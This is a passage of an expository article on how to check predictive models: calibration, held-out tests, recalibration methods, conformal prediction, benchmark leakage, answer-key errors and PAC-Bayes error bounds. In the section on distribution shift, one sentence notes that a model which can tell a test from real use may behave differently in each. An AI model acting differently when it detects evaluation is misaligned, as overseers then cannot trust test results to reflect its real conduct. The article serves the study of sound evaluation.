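Mathematicians are still working out how fast the average error can fall. The total error of Foster and Vohra's method over T days grows no faster than T^(2/3). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) reduces the exponent to about 0.663. The best lower bound cited in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) has an exponent of about 0.544.

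The guarantee depends on the forecaster learning each day's weather before making the next forecast. Without those outcomes, the two-worlds argument applies to a forecaster who randomises as much as to any other.

Foster and Hart use a simpler method, which also relies on outcomes, to correct another person's forecasts. Each time that person forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the method replaces the 70% with how often it rained after their earlier 70% forecasts. If it rained on 40% of those days, the corrected forecast is 40%.

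Foster and Hart conclude that calibration is the wrong test of expertise, since a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. But calibration is still worth having. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that, as long as their possible gains and losses are bounded, people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret in the long run, meaning that they could not have done better by consistently responding to some forecast value, say 70%, as if it had been another. The forecaster who randomises gives up coherence, however, because a number that depends on a coin toss doesn't report what anyone believes.

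### Checking a gauge by its own readings

Philosophers have studied a similar form of self-assessment that involves no outcomes. Jonathan Vogel introduced the best-known case in 2000, and *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) retells it. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has no reason to think so and no other way of knowing how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, notices that this matches the reading, and counts the reading as correct. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

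Nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong with this procedure, which philosophers call bootstrapping. A gauge that was stuck on "full" or gave random readings would also have scored ten out of ten. Since a perfect record was certain whether or not the gauge worked, by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the probability that the gauge works.

Barnett also describes a more direct kind of circularity. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it. But a knave would also have said "yes". If the three types were equally likely beforehand, the answer makes the probabilities 40% for a knight, 40% for a knave and 20% for a fool. Raymond now has some evidence that the islander isn't a fool, but none that helps him tell a knight from a knave.

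It is hard to say which step in Roxanne's reasoning is mistaken. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) discusses a version with colour vision, where trusting the source seems more natural. A person looks at a card that appears red and concludes that it is red. It follows that the card's apparent colour matches its real colour, so the person's colour vision worked. They repeat this with many more cards, find no errors, and infer that their colour vision is reliable.

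One diagnosis is that Roxanne's mistake was her first step, believing that the tank was full. Barnett defends a qualified form of the view behind this diagnosis, which is that nobody is justified in trusting a source without a prior reason to think it reliable. This requirement works well for fuel gauges, but it is dangerous to apply it to perception as a whole. If people need a reason to trust perception before they can justifiably believe what they see, and only perception can supply that reason, then nobody has any justified beliefs about their surroundings.

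Other philosophers accept the early steps but reject a later one. Vogel proposes that using a rule can never justify the belief that the same rule is reliable. Cohen replies by imagining an oracle who guarantees that anyone whose colour vision works n times in a row has reliable colour vision. After n successes, a person can simply deduce that their colour vision is reliable. Vogel must then either reject a valid deduction from justified premises or accept the absurd conclusion.

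Jonathan Weisberg instead proposes blocking any conclusion that the starting evidence does not itself support. For example, a card's looking red does not itself support the claim that colour vision is reliable, so that conclusion would be blocked. Cohen objects that, under this proposal, a person could know that a card looks red and is red but be unable to know that its apparent colour matches its real one. Barnett finds the same difficulty in Roxanne's case. Once Roxanne accepts that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can't reasonably stay undecided about whether the reading is correct.

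Cohen thinks that no step is fallacious, but that the person learns nothing from the test. Before looking at any card, a person who is entitled to trust appearances can suppose that the next card looks red, infer that it is red, and conclude that if it looks red, it is red. The same goes for every other colour. Any reason the person has to trust their colour vision existed before the test, and the test cannot add to it. Dawid's forecaster is in much the same position, certain of being calibrated before the first day and unable to learn otherwise from the record.

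Cohen acknowledges that this view entitles people to believe something about how well their eyes work without making any observations, which has "an air of 'pulling the rabbit out of the hat'". Cohen also accepts that looking at the cards provides a little evidence, since colours that kept changing would be a warning sign. But a steady fault, such as red things always looking green, might never produce such a sign.

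### When circularity is unavoidable

Roxanne could have checked her gauge in some other way, but there may be no independent way to check the most basic sources of belief. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, takes a source to be reliable if it would give mostly true beliefs in the kinds of situation that people normally meet, and treats a good track record as strong evidence of this. But people can compile a track record for the senses only by using them, and the same problem applies to memory and introspection. An essay published by Internet Infidels gives the example of arguing that perception must be reliable because its predictions come true, when only perception can show that they did.

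Alston nevertheless thought that a circular argument could justify believing that perception is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this requires people to be able to have justified perceptual beliefs without first having a justified belief that perception is reliable. If they can, the premises of the track-record argument are justified and can in turn justify its conclusion.

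A dissertation on the website Find Enlightenment objects that this proves too much. Alston accepted that crystal-ball gazing might be defended in the same way if it is reliable, yet nobody would be impressed by a gazer who used the ball to confirm its own predictions. The defence helps only people whose source is already reliable, and people with unreliable sources can produce an equally good record.

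It also doesn't support Roxanne, because a fuel gauge is not a basic source. She could check the gauge against a dipstick on each of the ten days. A gauge that picked at random from five equally likely levels would match the dipstick all ten times only about once in ten million attempts.

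## Held-out testing and recalibration

A learned system can be checked on a held-out sample, which is a set of labelled examples left out of its training. The model hasn't been trained on these examples, so its score can't come from memorising them.

### What a held-out sample gives

If a finished model gets a fraction e of the whole population wrong, an item drawn at random from that population has probability e of being one of those errors. The model's error rate on n such items is therefore an unbiased estimate of e, meaning that it equals e on average over all possible random samples. This holds for any model, however large or opaque.

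Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the test error is likely to stray from e:

P(|test error − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 5% when t = 0.043, so 1,000 items are enough to estimate an error rate to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes four times as many labels. Because the inequality holds for every possible e, its margin is wider than necessary when errors are rare. For a measured error rate of 10%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.9 points.

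A perfect score also puts an upper bound on the error rate. A model with a true error rate of 1% would get through 300 random items without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 300 correct answers in a row, an assessor can therefore rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n correct answers without a mistake rule out error rates above about 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct answers in a row.

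Besides the labelling, there is a cost in training data, since every reserved example is one fewer to learn from. This hardly matters with a million examples but can matter a lot with a few hundred. (Bounds computed from the training data avoid this cost, but they need other assumptions.)

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation reduces the waste by using every example for both training and testing, at different times. With 1,000 labelled examples, a developer might divide them at random into ten folds of 100, train a model on nine folds, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Every example then gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it, and the average of the 1,000 results estimates the error.

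This estimate applies to the training procedure, and only approximately to the deployed model. Each of the ten models learned from 900 examples, whereas the developer normally deploys an eleventh model trained on all 1,000. More data usually helps, so the estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic. Its margin of error is hard to calculate because any two of the ten models share 800 training examples, so their errors are not independent.

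Removing test items can distort the training set. Suppose a data set has 50 examples labelled "yes" and 50 labelled "no", and the procedure predicts whichever label is more common in the training set. If the developer leaves out one example at a time, leaving out a "yes" makes "no" the majority, and vice versa. The procedure is then wrong on all 100 held-out examples, although its error rate on a balanced population is 50%.

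Related examples can make held-out scores too high. If a hospital has several scans of each patient, random folds put some of a patient's scans in training and others in the test set, and a model can score well by recognising the patient. Keeping all of a patient's scans in one fold prevents this, but someone has to know which scans belong to the same patient.

Cross-validation is closer to self-checking than an ordinary test is, because it needs no data beyond the training set. It still requires labels, several training runs (rarely affordable for a large language model), and examples that fairly represent the inputs that matter.

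### Why calibration takes more labels than accuracy

A measured error rate is too high in some samples and too low in others, and these deviations cancel on average, but the expected calibration error (ECE) adds up absolute gaps, which can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers at 90% confidence, the share of correct answers will differ from 90% by about 5 points on average, just by chance. An ECE computed from such small groups therefore shows miscalibration that doesn't exist. With 2,000 answers in the group, the spurious gap shrinks to about half a point, but overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within very large groups.

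Wang works out the best compromise. Let m be the number of labelled answers, ε the model's error rate, and L the limit on how fast the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. With B groups, the error from averaging within groups is at most about L/B, and the error from chance is about √(εB/m). The two are equal when B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and the total error is then of the order of

(Lε/m)^(1/3).

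Wang also proves a lower bound of the same form, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, so no method of analysing a random sample can do much better in the worst case. Because the bound depends on the cube root of the number of labels, halving the estimation error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for accuracy. With L = 1 and an error rate of 10%, estimating ECE to within 0.02 takes about 12,500 labels, and to within 0.01 about 100,000.

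For the 14,042 questions of MMLU, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference at about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy. With Wang's inputs, L = 1.4 and ε = 0.16, the formula gives 0.025 for calibration, not 0.028. Both figures are only rough because the formula leaves out an unknown constant. On a subset of 250 questions, about the size of a single MMLU subject, the smallest detectable difference in calibration rises to 0.084, which is larger than most improvements that developers report.

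These floors are for the worst case, and the three models Wang tested on MMLU were easier cases. Their ECEs of 0.118, 0.143 and 0.262 almost exactly equal their average confidence minus their accuracy, so they were overconfident at nearly every confidence level. For a model like that, measuring the ECE is no harder than measuring accuracy. Measuring the ECE is harder for a nearly calibrated model that is slightly overconfident at some confidence levels and slightly underconfident at others.

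Wang also claims that an assessor who chooses which confidence levels to label can reduce the error to about √(ε/m), whatever L is. The proof wrongly assumes that a smoothly varying gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range of confidence. Smoothness only limits how fast the gap can change, so it can stay near zero over a wide range. The supporting experiments used the same three overconfident models, for which the problem is easy anyway.

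Held-out tests are also limited when errors are very rare. Suppose one model errs once in 10,000 answers and another twice. On 1,000 random questions, the first has a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second an 82% chance, so the test will seldom tell them apart. Wang shows that a calibration error as large as the error rate itself becomes detectable only when the number of labels times the error rate (m × ε) is about one or more. For the first model, that means at least 10,000 labels. As a model improves, checking its remaining errors takes more labels.

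### Recalibration

Held-out labels can also correct confidence values. The developer runs the finished model on a labelled calibration set, records each confidence and whether the answer was correct, and fits a function from confidence to the frequency of correct answers. The developer then applies that function to the confidence of every later answer, without changing the model.

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999, starts from the logit of the confidence c, z = log(c/(1 − c)). The logit is 0 at a confidence of 50% and grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%. The corrected confidence is

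c′ = σ(az + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a logit back into a probability.

The developer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. Changing a stretches or compresses the logits, and changing b moves them all up or down.

*Temperature scaling* divides the logits by a single parameter, T. With two classes, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. Dividing an image classifier's logits by T never changes which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. However, the order of confidence across images can change. With T = 2, a top-class confidence of 60% falls to 55% if one other class has the remaining 40%, but to 38% if four other classes share it equally.

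*Isotonic regression* assumes only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. It sorts the observed success rates by confidence. Wherever a rate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the neighbours and gives them their average, repeating until the rates never fall.

*Histogram binning* sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of its group that was correct.

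Suppose a calibration set has 50 answers at each of four confidence levels. The four methods would then give these corrections:

| Original confidence | Share correct | Temperature (T = 1.93) | Platt (a = 0.67, b = −0.23) | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
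| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Binning has zero ECE on the calibration set by construction, but it ranks answers at 0.7 above answers at 0.8 because of a difference of two correct answers, which could easily be chance. Measuring how well any of these methods worked therefore requires another set of labels.

More flexible recalibration methods can overfit small samples. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten items in every bin and warns that isotonic regression has no such safeguard. Platt scaling has little room to fit noise, and it preserves the ranking of answers as long as its slope, a, is positive. The slope was positive in all 22 model-task combinations in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

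Temperature scaling can fail badly on language models' stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted all four methods on half of each data set and measured the ECE on the other half. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ECE was 0.568 before correction. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. Temperature scaling did worse because no temperature can move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model is right 20% of the time but its stated confidence is always above 50%, temperature scaling can at best lower every confidence to about 50%, which leaves a gap of 30 points. Platt scaling can shift them below 50% because it also has the parameter b.

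On MMLU, the same model had an ECE of 0.176. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.021 and Platt scaling to 0.026, while binning raised it to 0.232. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective, while the other three methods performed similarly to one another. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) follows a common practice of using temperature scaling for image classifiers and Platt scaling for language tasks.

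*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. On yes-or-no tasks, the best methods by Brier score were Platt scaling and two similar methods that fit smooth curves. Binning looked good on ECE but often made the predictions worse overall. Recalibration clearly improved image networks, but for classical models on tabular data, no method consistently beat leaving the confidence unchanged. *CalArena* did not include language models.

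### Calibration without assumptions about the data

Smooth curves do better in these comparisons because real calibration gaps are usually fairly smooth. Without that assumption, the theory favours binning. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved that a method can be guaranteed to approach calibration as the calibration set grows, whatever population the data come from, only if its outputs take at most countably many values. Platt and temperature scaling don't meet this condition when the model's scores cover a continuous range, because they turn each different score into a different probability.

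Scores in a continuous range almost never repeat, so the calibration set has at most one outcome at any exact score. Each outcome could be a fair coin toss, or every score could have a fixed outcome, yes for some scores and no for others, with no pattern. If no score repeats, a sample can't distinguish these two cases. A method that has to be valid in both can't report a narrow range around 50%, because in the second case the true frequency at every score is 0% or 100%. More data doesn't help, because the new scores don't repeat either.

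Binning escapes by making a more modest claim, about the average frequency within a group. For a group with N labels, an observed share p̂ and observed variance V = p̂(1 − p̂), Gupta and colleagues prove that the true frequency is within

√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

of p̂, for all B groups at once, with probability at least 1 − α. With ten groups of 1,000 labels and α = 10%, the margin is at most 7 points, and about 5 points for a group where 90% of the answers are correct. A developer who wants a guarantee has a reason to use binning, and one who wants the best predictions on typical data has a reason to use a smooth curve.

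### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead uses held-out labels to return a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It does not assume that the model's confidence is informative.

Suppose a developer has a disease classifier, 99 reserved examples and a target of 90%. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each reserved example, compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis.
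2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is at most q. If q is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

Ranking the score of the new patient's true diagnosis alongside the 99 reserved scores shows why this works. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than q if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, with n reserved examples and a target of 1 − α, the developer takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

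This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor classifier also meets the 90% target, but only by returning long lists of diagnoses. Even the best model can't remove all uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues note that if the true answer to every yes-or-no question is decided by a fair coin toss, a valid 90% set must contain both answers at least 80% of the time.

The guarantee holds on average over patients. If four fifths of cases are routine, a method could include the correct diagnosis for 95% of them and only 70% of the difficult ones and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the coverage from a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 3 points, and with 999 examples by about 1 point. Exchangeability fails if the model trained on the reserved examples, which makes their scores too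 low and the returned sets too small. It also fails if the new patients differ systematically from the reserved ones.

### Using the same test repeatedly

The results above require the labels to be independent of the model. A test set loses this independence when developers choose models by their scores on it. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best will score about 55%. Hoeffding's inequality can allow for this if all the models exist before anyone sees a score. The margin then widens from 4.3 points for a single model to 7.3 points for all 1,000. If developers adjust each model in response to the previous score, this simple correction no longer applies.

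Image classification was the natural place to look for this problem because researchers had compared models on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small images), for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

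Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap from fitting models to the old test set, a distribution gap from real differences between the old and new images, and sampling error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error was only about 1 point. The order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less. If adaptivity were the main cause, later models should have lost the most, since their designers had more past scores to learn from. An image-recognition method from before the neural-network era, which scored only 35% on the original ImageNet test, lost 11 points too.

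Accuracy more likely fell because the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues chose only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. So a decade of reusing the test set did little visible damage here, which is reassuring for comparisons between models. It doesn't show that reuse is harmless on a smaller test, where it is easier to fit the noise.

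### Leakage into the training data

Language models learn from much of the public internet, where test questions and their answers also appear. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a well-known test of 500 software repairs and found that all three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this test.

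Developers usually search for leakage by matching strings of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, reports that a search of this kind across all the training data found overlap with test items in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data. The developers removed the matches for the 18 tests on which they report results, but acknowledge that the search misses paraphrases and translations.

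Training items that restate test items in different words may be the larger part of the contamination problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such items in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering all of its post-training data and 1% of the rest. They found at least one equivalent for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The standard filters they tried, even combined, removed only 11% of the matching pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of a logic-puzzle test, and Olmo's developers have since dealt with those copies.

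Whether all of this counts as leakage is debatable. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain solutions to that. A score on MBPP is still good evidence that a model can write such routines, but poor evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

Leakage can raise test scores substantially. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on data that included reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. The reworded items made up 4 in 10,000 of the training examples, the rate they estimated for natural duplicates. Accuracy on the other half of the test rose by 10 to 11 points. Related tests mostly did not improve in their experiments, so the models had learned something specific to the test. However, the effect varied between tests, and the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so this result shows what leakage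 could do but doesn't measure its effect on Olmo's score.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect of exposure under tighter control. Singh wrote 2,048 sets of programming tasks, each with four plausible answers and an arbitrary secret that determined which was right, so an unexposed model could only guess. Two copies of each model learned the secrets for opposite halves of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a baseline of 25%, and a gain of at least 2.8 points remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. Each copy saw the secrets in its half many times, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary leakage.

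### Errors in the reference answers

Labels can also be wrong. If a share r of the labels and a share e of the model's answers are wrong, the measured error rate is roughly e + r, as long as the two are seldom wrong on the same item. Label errors hardly matter when the model is wrong on 30% of items and the labels on 2%, but once the model is more accurate than the labels, most of the measured errors come from the labels.

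In some fields, strong models are now accurate enough that errors in the answer key can outnumber their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were first marked wrong, but when the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50, so most of the errors first counted against it were errors in the key.

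Checking only the disagreements can bias a score upwards, because it misses cases where the answer key and the model give the same wrong answer. The risk is small for calculations whose numerical answers are hard to guess, because two independent solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number. But Chandra and colleagues say that some of the physicists used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the solvers were not always independent.

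The same bias is more serious in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists audited six published tests. On three of them, the auditors blamed the test or its grading program for 148 of 152 apparent errors and the model for the other four. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equal expression √6P/18. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction. But the corrected test had 116 questions instead of 202, and the auditors had examined only questions that this model had failed in earlier runs. If it had failed all 86 of the dropped questions, dropping them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The audit is good evidence that many keys were wrong, but the corrected scores are less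 certain.

OpenAI's audit of the software test has a similar limitation, because it covered only 138 of the 500 tasks, selected because an earlier model often failed them. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of all 500 if the remaining tasks have no flaws. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct repairs for not following details that weren't in the instructions.

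Wrong reference answers also distort measured calibration. If a model has 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong, its measured accuracy is about 94% and it appears overconfident by 5 points. Recalibrating it on those answers would make it underconfident.

When the labels come from a language model acting as judge, the bias depends on the accuracy being measured. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If 50% of the answers are correct, it accepts 60% of them, and if 90% are correct, it accepts 84%. In general, when the true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share

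p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the share of correct answers it accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect answers it rejects. Anyone who knows q₁ and q₀ can solve this equation for θ. Estimating them takes human labels, about 200 in one of the examples that Lee and colleagues give, to obtain an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge can grade any number of further answers without reducing that requirement.

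### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Even a fresh, secret and perfectly labelled test set describes only the population it came from. The conformal procedure that covered 95% of routine cases and 70% of difficult ones meets its 90% target when 80% of cases are routine, but its coverage falls to 82.5% in a specialist clinic where half are difficult. A recalibrated model has the same weakness because its correction is fitted to the relation between confidence and accuracy in the original population. A model that can distinguish a test from real use can also behave differently in each, even when the inputs are alike.

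The ImageNet replication shows that even a small change in the data can matter. The best model's accuracy was 82.9% on the original images (95% confidence interval 82.5% to 83.2%), but 72.2% on new images from the same website and a similar period, which workers had selected under the same instructions. The original interval was a sound estimate for the original source, but a test set ten times as large from that source would have narrowed the interval around 83% without revealing the drop to 72%.

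## Error guarantees computed from the training data

Developers with few labels may not want to reserve any for testing. They can instead use learning theory to calculate an upper limit on a model's future error from its training error and a penalty for how much it could have memorised. This calculation still needs labels to measure the training error, and it usually gives a useful limit only for models trained in a special way.

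### How training data can limit future error

The margin from Hoeffding's inequality can cover 1,000 finished models at once if the developer divides the permitted failure probability, δ, equally among them. This also works for all the models that training could possibly produce, and the shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each model h a share P(h), with the shares adding up to at most 1, and lets the inequality fail for h with probability δP(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

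expected error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Because this covers all the models at once, it covers the one that training selects, however training selects it.

One way to assign the shares is to fix a code for describing models and give each model with a k-bit description a share of 2^(−k). With n = 30,000 examples and δ = 0.025, a 1,000-bit model has a margin of 10.8 percentage points. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a margin of about 1,900 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it guarantees nothing beyond the fact that an error rate can't exceed 100%.

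Models with longer descriptions carry a larger penalty because they have more room to memorise the training labels. Storing 30,000 random yes-or-no labels takes 30,000 bits. A 1,000-bit model that gets nearly all of 30,000 training labels right can't have stored them one by one, so it must have found a pattern, which should also hold for new examples from the same source.

### The PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound

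PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the same idea to neural networks without counting bits. They cover a randomised predictor, which draws a new set of weights from a probability distribution Q each time it answers. The version that Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) use in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* is

L(Q) ≤ (√(L̂(Q) + c) + √c)², where c = (KL(Q‖Q⁰) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n).

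- L(Q) is the predictor's expected error on new inputs, averaged over its random weights.
- L̂(Q) is its average error on n labelled training examples.
- Q⁰, the prior, is a distribution over weights that the developer fixes without using those n examples.
- KL(Q‖Q⁰), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(w)/Q⁰(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as Q moves away from the prior.
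- δ is the probability of drawing a training sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

Both distributions are usually bell curves, each centred on a set of weights. If every curve has the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between the two centres. With σ = 0.005, a divergence of 300 means training moved the centre by only about 0.12, counting all the weights together.

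The prior can't contain anything about these particular examples, so anything the predictor has memorised about them must move it away from the prior. The divergence measures that movement in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A divergence of 300 nats is about 433 bits, roughly enough to store 433 random yes-or-no labels. If the predictor gets 98% of 30,000 labels right, memorisation can explain only a small part of its accuracy.

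Suppose the training error is 0.02, the divergence is 300, n is 30,000 and δ is 0.025. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 9.5 and c is 309.5/60,000 = 0.00516. The bound is (0.1586 + 0.0718)² = 0.053, so the predictor's error on new inputs is at most 5.3%, with 97.5% confidence. The bound loosens as the divergence grows:

| KL(Q‖Q⁰) | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 10.3% |
| 3,000 | 23.9% |
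| 10,000 | 70.7% |
| 14,400 | 100% |

The bound becomes vacuous when the divergence reaches about half a nat per training example. Requiring more confidence has little effect: reducing δ from 2.5% to 0.1% raises the 5.3% limit by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Self-certified learning

A learning method is self-certified if it uses all the available data both to train a predictor and to produce a tight guarantee, or certificate, of the predictor's error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues do this in three steps:

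1. They train an ordinary network on 50% to 80% of the data and centre the prior on its weights.
2. Starting from the prior, they train the randomised predictor on all the data. The quantity they minimise is the bound itself, with a capped and rescaled log loss in place of the error rate, because training needs a measure that changes smoothly.
3. They compute the certificate on the data that the prior did not use, drawing 150,000 sets of weights to estimate the average error. For this step they use a tighter relative of the quadratic bound, which would give 4.7% instead of 5.3% in the example above.

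They tested the method on four public data sets (Bioresponse, Spambase, Har and Mammography) with 3,751 to 11,183 examples each. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on 90% of the data and computed test-set bounds from the other 10%. With all the data, the certificates were about as good as the test-set bounds. When they randomly deleted at least 75% of the data, the certificates were clearly tighter. When they deleted 98%, leaving 92 examples of Spambase and 75 of Bioresponse, the test-set bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the certificates stayed below 20% for Spambase and 50% for Bioresponse.

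This comparison favours self-certification because the test set was so small. A tenth of 92 examples is about nine, and even a perfect score on nine examples can't rule out an error rate of 31% at the confidence level used. The certificate used 18 to 46 examples (20% to 50% of the data). Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with 20% held out, but a developer with so few labels could hold out even more, or use cross-validation. They also note that Foong and colleagues, using synthetic data with one-dimensional inputs, found PAC-Bayes bounds to be at best about as tight as test-set bounds.

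The method's success comes mostly from its prior. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, varied the share of the training data used to learn the prior. On Spambase, a prior centred on random weights gave a certificate of 48.5%. A prior learned from half the data gave 12.7%, compared with a measured test error of 6.5%. When the prior was learned from 90% of the data, the certificate rose to 18.2% because few examples were left to compute it.

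In the best of these runs, the divergence was about 0.6, so the final predictor had hardly moved from the prior. Its test error was 6.5%, compared with 6.7% for the prior alone. Nearly all the learning therefore happened before training on the 1,840 examples used to compute the certificate, and those examples worked much like a held-out test set. *Self-Certifying Classification by Linearized Deep Assignment* (Boll, Zeilmann and colleagues, 2022) divides the data in the same way and calls the second part a validation set. Self-certification also allows further training on those labels, with an explicit penalty in the bound.

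These certificates cover a randomised predictor, but people normally deploy a single fixed network. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certify an ordinary network by comparing it with a simpler one that has a good error bound. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the simpler network's error was at most 2.45%. The two networks disagreed on at most 1% of inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled images, so the ordinary network's error was at most 3.45%. Its measured test error was 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same approach gave a bound of 35%, against a measured error of 5.8%. They obtained their tightest bounds, 1.8% and 17.4%, through held-out testing, by training the simpler network on a random subset of the labelled examples and testing it on the rest.

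### Bounds for large language models

A large language model has billions of weights, so its full description is far too long for the formulas above unless the data are even larger. Researchers have therefore either counted each token (a word or part of a word) as a data point or bounded only the small change that later training makes to an existing model.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) measure the amount of training data in tokens when they compute their guarantee. They studied the Pythia models at points in training where the models had seen about 20 tokens per weight, and stored each weight in only 4 bits. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the guaranteed loss is about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gives the actual next token a typical probability of 14%, while a loss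 of 3.8 nats means 2.2%. The guarantee is loose but still informative, because uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens would give the actual next token a probability of only 0.002%.

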